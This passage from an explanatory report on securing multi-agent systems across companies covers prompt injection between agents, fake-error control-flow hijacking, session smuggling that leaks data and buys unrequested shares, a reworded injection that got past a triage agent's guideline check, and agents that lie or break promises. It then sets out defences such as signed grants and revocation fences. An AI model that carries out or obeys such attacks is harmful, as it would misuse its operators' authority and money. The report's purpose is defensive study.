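An LLM has no such separation. The harness joins the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the courier's message into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model predicts a likely continuation from the whole sequence. Labels can show where the message starts and who sent it, but the model processes them like any other text. Training makes a model more likely to follow its operator's text than an outsider's, but doesn't guarantee this, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version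 works. Schneider (2026) writes in *AI agents as attack pivots* that prompt injection exploits this shared channel for instructions and data, along with the agent's autonomy.

The purchasing agent also can't ignore every outside request. If the courier's agent asks for the goods to be at the rear gate by noon, a useful agent passes that on. Whether a request is legitimate depends on what the sender has a right to ask for, and the purchasing agent can't determine that from the wording alone.

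Models may also be less careful when the request comes from another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models that were current in July 2025. They built agents that could run commands on a computer and tried to make them install malware by three routes:

- The attacker typed the request to the agent directly. Of the 18 models, 17 complied.
- An innocent user asked a question, and the agent retrieved a document in which the attacker had planted the request. This worked on 15 models.
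- One agent retrieved the planted document and passed the request to a second agent, which could run commands. All 18 models complied.

The models that had resisted the typed request or the planted document ran the same commands when another agent asked. This is the main evidence for the claim that models trust their peers too much, but it is weaker than the headline figure of 100% suggests. Only one model had resisted the typed request and three the planted document, so the comparison is based on at most four refusals. The figures also count models, not attempts, so they don't show how often each model would comply. In the test where another agent made the request, both agents belonged to one system, where doing what another agent asks is a sensible default.

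There are still good reasons to expect such an effect. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that developers designed the models' safety mechanisms for conversations with people. Many systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the agents below it carry out its instructions without checking them independently. The first agent may also restate a planted request as an ordinary job, so that the second sees a familiar sender and no trace of the document the request came from. Yang and colleagues warn that a summary or translation can drop the origin and purpose of a request even when each exchange is valid on its own. The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between the agents, because the first agent delivers the text in its normal messages. A courier that has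 never dealt with the carrier could reach the carrier's booking agent through the retailer's agent.

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with agents that act for different people. A student who wanted to get near another person asked a mutual acquaintance to host a gathering and invite the target, without revealing who was behind it. Nothing in the invitation itself would have looked wrong to the target's agent. In one of two configurations, the acquaintance's agent kept the secret and the target booked the gathering, while in the other it revealed the student's involvement. The attack often failed because the student's agent refused to send the request or the acquaintance's agent never sent the invitation, but the refusals were unreliable.

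### A false error message inside one system

An attacker can also get a harmful action without openly asking for it. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies systems in which agents report back after each step and those reports determine which agent is called next. It describes an attack called control-flow hijacking, in which data, such as the contents of a file, imitates metadata, such as the status reports and error messages that steer the work.

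A user asks to see a file, and the orchestrator sends a file-reading agent to open it. An attacker has written a fake error message in the file, saying that it can be opened only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error. To finish the job, the orchestrator tells a code-running agent to run the file, and the attacker gains control of the computer. The file-reading agent is a confused deputy because it turned the attacker's text into a report that the orchestrator trusts.

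The researchers tested this on three open-source frameworks for building such systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. On average across models, a malicious web page led the systems to run the attacker's code 45% to 64% of the time. Earlier prompt-injection techniques almost never did so, which suggests that the attack worked because of the false error report.

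One agent's refusal did not always stop an attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

The study dates from March 2025 and covers agents that work for one user inside one system. No one appears to have published a repeat of it on 2026 models, and newer models may well recognise a fake error more often. But the method would carry over to agents run by different operators. A courier's agent can falsely report that a booking has failed and suggest a remedy, and a purchasing agent that is good at solving problems will tend to try it.

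### Extra messages in an open session

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack called agent session smuggling. It relies on two agents in an A2A session remembering what they have said to each other. In the demonstrations, the user's financial assistant consulted a research assistant that the attacker controlled.

1. The user asks for market news. The financial assistant opens a session and sends the request to the research assistant.
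2. Before it answers, the research assistant sends messages of its own. In the first demonstration, these were harmless-looking questions, as if it needed to clarify the task. In the second, they were extra requirements that led the financial assistant to use a tool unrelated to the news. The financial assistant dealt with each message as part of the job.
3. The research assistant returns the news summary, and the exchange ends normally.

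The user sees only the summary. The researchers could see the middle step because they used a developer's screen that shows every internal action. An ordinary chat window would probably hide these actions.

In the first demonstration, the attacker obtained the user's chat history, the financial assistant's instructions, and a list of its tools with the exact inputs each one takes. The log has 17 entries between the request and the answer. In the second demonstration, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. This attack assumed that the attacker already knew about the share-buying tool, but an attacker could use the first attack to find out about it.

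A malicious agent can adapt each question to the last answer, whereas a planted document gives an attacker only one attempt. The questions don't have to look suspicious, because A2A allows a remote agent to pause a task and ask for more information. Palo Alto Networks expects the same problem in any protocol that keeps a memory of the conversation, and does not call it a flaw in A2A. Its researchers ran both agents in a setup that represents two operators. The company had not seen the attack in real use and gives no success rate. It sells products meant to stop such attacks.

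### Two findings in deployed software

The other public evidence comes from software in actual use. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a weakness that Pillar Security found in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. A triage agent there read code changes proposed by anyone and could label and comment on them. A second, more powerful agent acted on comments that began with a certain word, but only if a trusted account had posted them. The triage agent posted through a user account that counted as trusted, so anyone who could get the triage agent to post the right comment could give orders to the second agent.

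Lisichkin tried this in a copy of the setup. At first the model ignored his planted text because it was instructed to check each proposal against the project's guidelines. He then presented the comment as a step that the guidelines required, and the triage agent posted it. The second agent started up. It had unrestricted use of the command line, which would let an attacker steal its access token. The attacker could not change the code with the token, but could edit other people's comments and submit reviews, and so could forge a conversation in which a maintainer (one of the people in charge of the code) asked for an automated review and the reviewer approved a malicious change.

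Google accepted the report in June 2026 and made the repository more secure, but it paid no reward. It said that a maintainer would still have had to merge the change, and that it does not reward reports that depend on deceiving a person. Shortly after the first discovery, Google had added another pair of agents with the same weakness, in which a public-facing agent could trigger one that writes code. Those workflows were gone by early July, and Google said any code would have had to pass an internal review before reaching the codebase.

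Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in production, which is partly right. Google was running the vulnerable configuration, and another researcher had already made the live triage agent print a harmless marker. But Lisichkin describes triggering the second agent only in his copy. Both agents also belonged to Google, so the attack went from a member of the public to one operator and did not reach another.

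The second finding made news in October 2026. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, tested agents at Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government agency and the US federal government. The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that all six acknowledged vulnerabilities connected with MCP. Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. The May preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gains abilities that only another protocol offers. For example, an agent might receive an instruction over MCP and pass it as an A2A task to a second agent, which trusts the task because it came from an agent it works with. Each protocol checks only what enters through it, so the transfer between them goes unchecked.

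Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec disagrees that this is a new class of attack and considers it essentially a kind of prompt injection, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. The most serious of the reported flaws, with a severity score of 8 out of 10, supports his view. In a Google tool that connects agents to databases, a specially written parameter made the tool follow a redirect to an address inside the company's own network. This type of bug, called server-side request forgery, is older than LLMs. Google fixed it by checking addresses, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that either the bug or the fix depended on a second agent. The Rapid7 flaw scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

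The new name may still help operators, because it draws attention to a place where checks are often missing. But Infobae, a news site, describes the malicious instructions as passing between agents of the same organisation. So neither finding shows one company's agent attacking another's. The Unit 42 demonstrations come closest, but they took place in a laboratory.

### False reports

A report can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. The carrier's agent may say that a road is closed when it is open, either because it is lying or because its own information is wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that test opposite sides of this problem.

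In the first, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' areas overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The researchers compared its decisions with those of a simple rule that trusts every scout and a rule that excludes the liar once two others have contradicted it. As the lying became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route choices fell to 62%, while the newer and more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

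The second experiment tested whether groups use facts that only one member knows. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that should have decided the choice was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models chose correctly in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from chance. When one agent had all the facts, nearly every model approached 100%, so the failures came from how the agents exchanged and weighed information.

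Telling an agent to distrust any report that contradicts the rest would help against the lying scout in the first experiment, but it would do harm in the second, where the lone dissenter was right and the group would become even more likely to ignore it. Telling the agent to take lone dissenters more seriously would help in the second experiment but make the group more vulnerable to the lying scout in the first.

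A simple calculation shows why no general level of suspicion solves both problems. Suppose that a share *p* of the reports that contradict everyone else are lies and the rest are decisive facts, and that the agent believes a share *t* of such reports without being able to tell which are which. It goes wrong when it believes a lie or ignores a fact, so its error rate is

*pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*).

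If half of the reports are lies, the error rate is 50% for any value of *t*. If 80% are lies, the agent does best to believe none of them, but it is still wrong 20% of the time because it misses every decisive fact. A check that correctly tells lies from facts nine times out of ten lowers the error rate to 10% in both cases.

Learning more about the particular claim therefore helps where becoming generally more trusting or more suspicious does not. Anthropic points out that people's trust depends on the circumstances. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. The retailer could take the carrier's word on where a truck is, since the carrier can see it and gains little by lying. It could ask for proof when the carrier claims extra costs.

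Anthropic tested only its own models in artificial settings, and an agent whose operator has warned it about unreliable sources might do better. Trust alone also can't solve the problem in the second experiment, where an agent may never mention the fact that matters. It could help to ask each agent what it knows that the others may not, though the experiment did not test this.

### Defences against hidden instructions

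A *fixed message format* leaves little room for an instruction. The retailer can require the courier's agent to fill in a form, and ordinary software can reject anything that doesn't fit the form before it reaches a model.

| Field | What the software accepts | What a dishonest courier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | A number that the retailer issued to this courier | Report on the wrong job |
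| Status | Accepted, collected, delivered or failed | Report a delivery that never happened |
| Price | An amount up to the agreed limit | Overcharge within the limit |
| Arrival time | Year, month and day in that order, then the hour | Promise a time it cannot meet |
| Remarks | Short text, which goes to staff and never to the agent | Mislead the person who reads it |

The format also prevents the confusion over 03/04. Its weakness is the last column, since a false statement fits the form as well as a true one. The format also removes part of the reason for using LLM agents, their ability to handle requests nobody foresaw. If the purchasing agent has to read the remarks, it is again exposed to prompt injection.

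*Marking content as untrusted* still allows free text. The harness puts labels around the courier's message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as information only. This takes little work, but it depends on the model respecting the labels. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 of the prompt injection defences tested. A defence may stop a list of known attack texts and still fail against someone who changes the text after each attempt. Marking is worth having as a first layer, but it should not be the only safeguard before an outsider's message can affect a truck.

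Palo Alto Networks recommends *context grounding*, in which the client's software records the purpose of a session at the start and ends the session if the other agent's messages drift from it. This could have stopped the share purchase, which had nothing to do with market news. The company gives no test results, and the method would struggle to catch an attack whose questions stay on the subject. In a second experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about one weekday, a normal question for a student to ask, and an adversary combined the answers. In every run, the professor's agent revealed the free times and named the events on the calendar. To prevent this, the professor's agent would have to give out less in every answer (for example, free times without event names) or keep track of what it has told everyone.

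*Checking before action* is the strongest of these defences because it does not depend on how the model interprets the message. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the model only proposes an action, and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry it out. The carrier could use such a rule to stop its booking agent from sending a truck to a new address without the retailer's signed approval. The line in the product sheet that diverted the televisions could still have fooled the supplier's sales agent, but the truck would have stayed on its route. According to SC Media, no mainstream software for running agents has adopted CaMeL. A company can still write its own rules for the few actions that could do serious damage.

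Such rules can fail if they check the wrong thing. Google's second pair of agents had a rule that allowed only commands starting with the names of two approved programs, but Lisichkin showed that one of those programs can launch other programs. The rule also did not cover the agent's tool for writing files, so an attacker could have the agent write a harmful script and then run it with an approved command. A rule that limits the result, such as where a truck may go, is harder to evade than one that limits the wording of a command, as long as it covers every way to reach that result.

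Splitting an agent in two can also help. SC Media describes the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching sensitive systems, and changing things in the outside world. The carrier's booking agent has all three. The carrier could let one agent read messages and another book trucks, but this would achieve little if the first could send the second any text. Google's repository had such a division, and a free-text comment was enough to get past it. The reading agent should therefore pass on only fixed fields like those in the table. How much authority the booking agent should have is a question of delegation.

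### Cross-checking and human confirmation

None of these measures shows whether the courier delivered the goods. To check that, the retailer needs a second source, such as the scan at the warehouse door. Its software could hold the payment until the scan confirms the courier's "delivered" message.

Cross-checking works only if the sources can contradict each other. The lying scout was detectable because the others reported on some of the same ground, but no other source can contradict the courier about a fact that only the courier can observe. The sources must also be independent. Several agents that repeat one false entry from a shared record count as a single source. Each check takes time, so it makes sense to start with the claims that trigger the release of money or goods.

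A person can confirm the actions that remain too risky to automate. Palo Alto Networks considers this the most effective defence against session smuggling, provided that the request reaches the person through a channel the model can't influence. Fixed software should generate the on-screen text from the action itself, for example "buy 10 shares" or "send truck to new address". If the agent writes the explanation, an attacker who has misled the agent can mislead the person too. The forged review in Lisichkin's scenario targeted this weakness. The maintainer would still have made the final decision, but based on comments an attacker had rewritten.

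People also stop reading carefully if they have to approve everything. The retailer would do better to ask for confirmation only when a delivery address changes, a payment exceeds a set amount or a new partner receives its first job. The person who approves a new address should call the partner on the number in the contract, not one given in the message.

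## Delegating authority across operators and withdrawing it

A misleading message does the most damage when the agent that reads it can spend money or move goods. Another company often grants that authority. For example, the retailer may ask the supplier's agent to arrange transport, which may then pass the job to a freight broker's agent. The authority can grow at each handoff without anyone noticing.

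### How valid handoffs add up to too much authority

Suppose the retailer lets the supplier's agent book shipping for one order of televisions within 48 hours, for up to $2,000, billed to the retailer. The supplier is also a regular customer of the carrier and has its own credential there, with a $20,000 limit. When the supplier's agent asks for a truck, the carrier's booking agent checks the supplier's own credential, finds it valid, and accepts a $9,000 booking.

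The supplier's agent had permission to book, and the carrier checked that the request came from a customer in good standing, but it did not check what the retailer had allowed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of existing authorisation software, which tends to reduce a chain of delegation to its most recent caller. A2ABreak found that an agent further down a chain cannot tell who started it, so A2A does little to prevent the problem. Even an honest supplier's agent may exceed what the retailer allowed, by misplacing a decimal point or obeying a planted instruction.

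The remedy is a rule called *attenuation*: the authority at each hop must lie within the authority at the hop before, limited by purpose, amount and time. If *A*₀ is the set of actions that the first principal allows and *A*ᵢ the set that the agent at hop *i* may take, then

*A*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀.

An agent may try to pass on more authority than it received, so the carrier can't rely on the last grant in the chain alone. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all the unexpired grants along the chain, which means the smallest amount and the earliest deadline apply. If the supplier gives the broker $1,500 and 24 hours, the broker has that much. If the supplier writes $5,000 instead, the broker still has only $2,000, the smallest limit in the chain.

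The supplier's $20,000 limit is the most business the carrier is willing to do with the supplier. It could reduce what the supplier's agent may book for the retailer but never increase it, so it doesn't belong at the top of this chain.

### What proof of the original grant is worth

If the carrier sees only the supplier's credential, it will book up to $20,000 of carriage in the retailer's name, even though the retailer allowed only $2,000. It may also book carriage after the 48 hours have passed, or for goods the retailer never ordered. The retailer might recover the money from the supplier, but it would have to argue its case first.

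If the carrier requires proof of the original grant, it should book at most $2,000, the smaller of the two limits, and nothing after the deadline. This works only if the carrier adds up the bookings, because ten bookings of $2,000 each would all pass if it checked each one against the grant separately.

| What the carrier checks | Most that the supplier's agent can book |
|---|---|
| The supplier's credential only | $20,000 |
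| The grant, for each booking separately | $20,000, in ten bookings of $2,000 |
| The grant, with a running total | $2,000 |
| The grant, with a running total at each of three carriers | $6,000 |

The last row assumes that the grant is valid at any carrier and that carriers don't share information about bookings. The retailer can avoid that outcome by naming one carrier in the grant, or by tracking the total itself and confirming each booking. Naming the carrier is simpler, but it leaves the supplier's agent without an alternative when that carrier is full.

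### Experiments on a chain of four participants

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested whether an agent at the end of an A2A chain can check the authority it inherits. They used an invented medical claim. A client program starts it, a patient's agent sets out what the claim may cover, a hospital's agent validates it, and an insurer's agent decides on payment. They built four configurations, each adding a layer to the one before:

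- C0 is the ordinary A2A workflow without extra protection.
- C1 adds a signed description of the current caller.
- C2 adds evidence of the original authorisation, which travels down the chain. It contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the permitted terms, the delegation path, a validity period and a single-use number. The participants protect it with a secret key that they share.
- C3 adds a signature on every request, made with a private key that only the sender holds.

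The researchers then tried 15 attacks, including posing as another agent, changing the amount or the beneficiary, adding an unauthorised agent to the path, and replaying old messages. The prototype rejected 14. The successful attack expanded the authority that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent by adding permission to approve reimbursements. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it had no attenuation rule and never compared the permissions at one hop with those at the next. The researchers tested this check in isolation, so the result doesn't show that an outsider without the shared key could get through the whole system.

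A separate experiment matters more for companies that only partly trust each other. The researchers gave the hospital's agent the shared key, which it needed for its normal work, and had it raise the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000. The agent recalculated the hash, produced new evidence with the shared key, and signed the request with its own private key. The request passed every check because the evidence proved only that someone with the shared key had made it. If the retailer, supplier and carrier protected their grants the same way, the supplier could change $2,000 to $20,000 without the carrier detecting it.

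Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle to such checks. In C3, local security processing took a median of 5.1 milliseconds, excluding network time. The data grew from 513 bytes in C0 to 3,870 bytes in C3. All 400 normal runs succeeded, and five of the attacks failed in all 100 repetitions, but repeating a fixed attack on software with fixed rules gives little evidence about other attacks.

The researchers also ran everything on one computer, with a fixed path and keys handed out in advance. They did not test what happens when two copies of a request arrive at once, or when a server restarts, which erases the prototype's record of used numbers. They also did not test how to withdraw a key. Companies that deal with each other over months would face all these problems.

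### What the grant must contain

The hospital's trick fails if the retailer signs the grant with a private key that only it holds. The carrier checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The supplier's agent can forward the grant, but if it changes the amount, the signature no longer matches.

The grant also has to be specific. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026), a study of agents that handle approval tokens, recommends tying each token to the requester, the approver, the resource, the action, the recipient, the purpose and an expiry time. The carriage grant would name the supplier's agent, the retailer, the order, the booking of a truck, the delivery address, the reason for the journey and the end of the 48 hours. It also needs the carrier's name, the $2,000 total and a unique number the carrier can use to keep count. The researchers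 based these recommendations on attacks they observed, but did not test the recommendations as defences.

Many login tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. To make a stolen grant useless, the retailer can include the public key of the supplier's agent in the grant, and the carrier can require that agent to sign each booking with the matching private key. The carrier should track used bookings and used grants separately. Donno and colleagues point out that the sender of a genuine, newly signed request can still be trying to reuse a spent authorisation.

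To pass only part of its authority to the broker, the supplier can ask the retailer for a narrower grant, since it can't edit a document the retailer signed, or attach its own signed statement naming the broker's key and a limit of $1,500. The carrier then checks both signatures and applies the smaller limit. Some credential formats, such as *macaroons*, have this kind of narrowing built in. The holder of a macaroon can add restrictions but not remove them, because each restriction goes into a new keyed hash calculated from the last one, and the holder passes on only the newest hash. Checking a macaroon requires the original secret key, so macaroons suit a company that checks credentials it issued itself. Between companies, a version based on public keys avoids sharing that secret.

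A record of who authorised an action does not by itself keep the action within the permissions given. *HDP* (2026), short for Human Delegation Provenance, proposes a token that links an agent's action to the person who authorised it. According to a comparison by Donno and colleagues, HDP leaves the application to narrow permissions. A carrier could learn from such a token that the retailer started the job and still book a $9,000 truck if its software never compared the price with the limit.

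### What each operator must trust

The OAuth login standards do not fully cover delegating and withdrawing authority across operators. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), they were not designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents. Several proposals fill this gap, and they differ most in whom the operators have to trust.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) relies on a central service called the Provider. Users register themselves and their agents with it and set a policy on who may contact those agents. To reach the carrier's agent, the supplier's agent requests the carrier's contact details and a one-time key from the Provider. The two agents use that key to derive a secret known only to them, and the carrier's agent returns an access token encrypted with that secret. The agents then communicate without the Provider until the token expires or reaches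 its maximum number of requests.

SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the rules and that nobody tampers with its registries, although the Provider may try to learn whom its users contact. The retailer, the supplier and the carrier would all have to accept such a Provider. SAGA also protects the agent that receives a request, but in the carriage case the loss falls on the retailer, which is not part of that exchange. A SAGA token could limit the supplier's agent to twenty messages by Friday, but it would not show the carrier that the retailer had set a limit of $2,000.

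*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) extends the JSON Web Token, a common format for signed statements about a user or program. An identity provider, the server that issues login tokens, registers each agent and the workflows it may carry out. Each token lists the workflow, the current step, the chain of agents and the holder's public key, and includes a checksum of the agent's prompt, tools and settings. A shim, a small program inside each agent's software, calculates the checksum and requests the token. If someone has changed the agent's tools since registration, the checksum no longer matches and the identity provider refuses the request.

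Within one company, this is a useful check on whether an approved agent is running. Between companies, the carrier has to trust both the identity provider and a shim on the supplier's computers. The shim can report its own checksum, but a dishonest supplier that controls the machine could presumably alter the shim so that it still reports the expected value. Goswami includes hardware attestation, in which a protected part of the processor certifies the software, as an option. He reports that a prototype blocked every attack tried, but leaves the full experimental results to a later paper.

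*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a June draft, says that the issuing server SHOULD check that every agent in a chain is registered and that each parent authorised the handoff. Because this is only a recommendation, two products could both follow the draft even if only one of them makes this check, which is the most important one for delegation between operators. The companies running the agents would also have to agree on whose server registers them all.

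*AIP* (2026), the Agent Identity Protocol, lets agents narrow the authority they delegate without contacting a central server. It uses a signed JSON Web Token for a single hop and a Biscuit token for longer chains. Each agent can add restrictions to a Biscuit token before passing it on. The carrier would need the retailer's genuine public key and software that applies every restriction. The comparison by Donno and colleagues lists only expiry as AIP's protection against replay, so a copied token might work until it expires.

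| Design | Whom or what the carrier must trust | Can the carrier check the retailer's $2,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | The Provider and its registries | No, the token limits contact between two agents |
| Agentic JWT | The identity provider and the supplier's shim | Only if the companies add a spending limit to the workflow or token |
| AIP | The retailer's public key and its own checking software | Yes, if the retailer writes the limit into the token |

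For three companies with contracts and few handoffs, a grant that the retailer signs and the carrier checks requires the least trust. The companies can sign and check it with the keys they exchanged along with their contracts. A service like SAGA's Provider makes more sense in a marketplace, where participants already depend on a central party to admit newcomers and remove those that misbehave.

### Why cancelling the grant leaves work running

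Six hours after issuing the grant, the retailer cancels because its customer no longer wants the televisions. By then the supplier's agent has queued a booking for the next morning. It has also exchanged the grant for a session credential at the carrier and handed part of the job to the broker's agent, which runs on another company's server. The queue will send the booking without rechecking the grant. The session credential has its own expiry time, and nobody has told the broker about the cancellation.

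Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual stop signals can leave work running and credentials in use. An A2A cancellation is a request that the other agent try to stop, and a positive reply doesn't prove that all the work has ended. Revoking an OAuth token stops that token from working, but credentials derived from it may remain in use. A process that has shut down may have left jobs running on other machines.

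Stopping every agent that handled the order would also be wrong, because the broker may be moving goods for another retailer, whose permission is still valid.

Short-lived tokens reduce the problem. Goswami's draft suggests a lifetime of five minutes, so a stolen token would soon stop working. But an agent that needed a valid token throughout the 48 hours would have to renew it about 576 times, and if the issuing server failed, legitimate bookings would quickly stop too. Expiry also doesn't stop a job the carrier has already accepted, unless the carrier checks the authority again before the truck leaves.

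### A protocol for proving that authority has ended

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause anything new. Applied to the carriage case, it works as follows:

1. The retailer's authorisation server permanently retires the grant. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The server also fixes a list of every system that the grant could reach and every message still in transit. Zhu and Wang call this step the *cut*.
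2. The systems on the list identify all jobs, credentials and sub-agents that depend on the retired grant.
3. Each system that can put an action into effect, such as the carrier's dispatch software, installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects anything relying on the retired grant. The carrier may have accepted a booking after the cut but before its fence was in place, and it must issue a receipt for each of these.
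4. The companies account for every message in transit. The supplier's outgoing queue and the carrier's incoming queue can both look empty while a booking is travelling between them, so each message has its own identifier and must end as accepted, rejected or expired.
5. Each system signs a report, and a verifier combines them. The verdict is *quiescent* if nothing can still act under the grant, *not quiescent* if something can, and *indeterminate* if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns a missing report into a success.

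When one retailer withdraws its grant, the broker's agent may continue a job under another retailer's grant if that grant is still valid and covers the same job by itself. The agent can't simply relabel the job, and it has to stop if the job needed both retailers' consent.

Zhu and Wang list eleven assumptions. Nine support the claim that the verifier never reports quiescence falsely, and the other two concern whether it eventually reports quiescence at all. The demanding ones are that the list of systems includes every system the grant can reach, that every system that can cause an effect will enforce a fence, and that the companies can track every message between them. Signatures must also be unforgeable, and records must survive a crash. If the broker runs a system that the others cannot inspect or fence, the correct verdict is indeterminate. Better analysis of the remaining evidence cannot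 change this, because a broker that has stopped and one with a hidden job can look exactly alike from outside.

The mathematical proofs hold only under these assumptions. The practical evidence is 17 test cases, which all ended as the researchers expected. In the most informative ones, a separate process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry it out anyway. The late action went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. The software rejected it in both cases with a cut and a fence. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a second process started from out-of-date information. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records.

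These tests give good reason to think that the fence, not the cancellation message, stops the late action. They don't show that the method works between companies, because they used no real provider, network connection or payment, and the actions were entries in a local file. To use the method, a carrier would have to change its dispatch software, and a company that gains from late bookings has little reason to cooperate unless its contract requires it.

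The retailer can get some of the benefit with less work. Its contract can require the carrier to check a list of withdrawn grants just before dispatching each truck, and to return a signed statement of which bookings it stopped and which trucks had already left. Incident response must handle the trucks that have left, since withdrawing authority does not reverse actions already taken.

### Whether a permitted action serves its purpose

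Suppose the supplier's agent books a refrigerated truck for $1,900. The retailer signed the grant, the booking is for the right order, the price is under the limit, and the deadline hasn't passed, so every check succeeds. But televisions don't need refrigeration and an ordinary truck costs $700, so the grant still allowed a $1,200 loss, although it prevented one of $20,000.

A signature can't show why an agent chose an action. If an attacker's message has misled the supplier's agent, the agent can still sign with its real key under the retailer's real grant. A token can state a purpose, but someone still has to decide which actions fit it. *When Approval Becomes Execution* therefore advises agents to treat an approval token as a claim to check against policy. This check relies on the agent's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence.

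Goswami comes closest to encoding purpose, by tying each token to an approved step in a workflow. This would stop the supplier's agent from skipping a required approval. But the person who wrote the workflow had to guess which steps would serve the retailer, and a step such as "book a truck" still allows the agent to book the wrong truck. More detailed workflows would catch more mistakes, but each new one would have to be registered, and companies would lose some of the flexibility they use agents for. Goswami also concedes that his software has difficulty telling a normal change in an agent's prompt from an injected instruction, and that he has not yet tested this across a range of real situations.

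Checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many of them. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, in *Securing Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that manages a mobile network and gradually lowers the priority of emergency services. Every change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a required recovery time, even though no attacker is involved. Similarly, a supplier's agent could split one load into four small bookings, each sensible by itself, and use up the $2,000 on trucks that leave half empty.

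The retailer can express part of its purpose as conditions that software can check. It could add the type of truck, the number of pallets and a maximum price per mile to the grant, and require a person to approve anything outside those terms. These conditions would have flagged the refrigerated truck. They could also block a good decision, such as paying extra for the only truck available before a storm, and someone at the retailer would then have to decide whether the agent's choice was sensible.

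## Preventing and settling conflicts between agents

A grant limits what one agent may do for one principal, but two agents can each stay within a valid grant and still work against each other. Suppose the carrier has one free truck on Friday. The retailer has told its purchasing agent to get the televisions into the warehouse before a Saturday sale. The supplier has told its sales agent to use the same truck for refrigerators it owes another customer. Both agents are allowed to edit the booking. The purchasing agent assigns the truck to the televisions, the sales agent reassigns it to the refrigerators, and the purchasing agent changes it back.

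The retailer and the supplier are separate companies with no common manager to choose a load, so their agents can keep editing the booking until the truck leaves with whichever load was entered last.

### How conflicts start

The two orders are incompatible because no booking satisfies both companies. If a second truck ran on Friday afternoon, both loads could go, but the agents might still compete for the morning truck. Such competition can be very wasteful. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, the agents had no other way to coordinate and flooded the system with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

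Agents also clash when one misreads what another is doing. The sales agent might correct a postcode in the booking, and the purchasing agent might mistake the correction for tampering and undo it. Too much caution also causes trouble. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents built on GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, describes a game with a bridge that can collapse. Each agent waited for the other to step onto it, and the game stalled.

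An explanation may be enough to end a misunderstanding between agents. But when their principals' orders are incompatible, such as when both need the same truck at the same time, one principal has to wait or give way.

### How often honest agents get in each other's way

Agents often fail together even when their goals are compatible, and an operator who doesn't know this will suspect hostility too readily. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured such failures with 652 programming tasks, in which two agents each add a different feature to the same software. The researchers had checked that the features could work together, but adding them requires changes to overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the software, though it can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge both sets of changes and test both features.

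Agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Letting the agents message each other did not significantly change their success rate, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan at the start, the changes clashed in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% without a plan. But two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still choose values that didn't work together. Similarly, the purchasing agent and the booking agent could agree on who fills in the date and still read 03/04 differently.

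The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't been told. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The other 26% were failures to exchange information, such as one agent never answering a question. Since the agents worked on separate copies, neither could check the other's claims. The same problem arises when companies keep their systems closed to each other.

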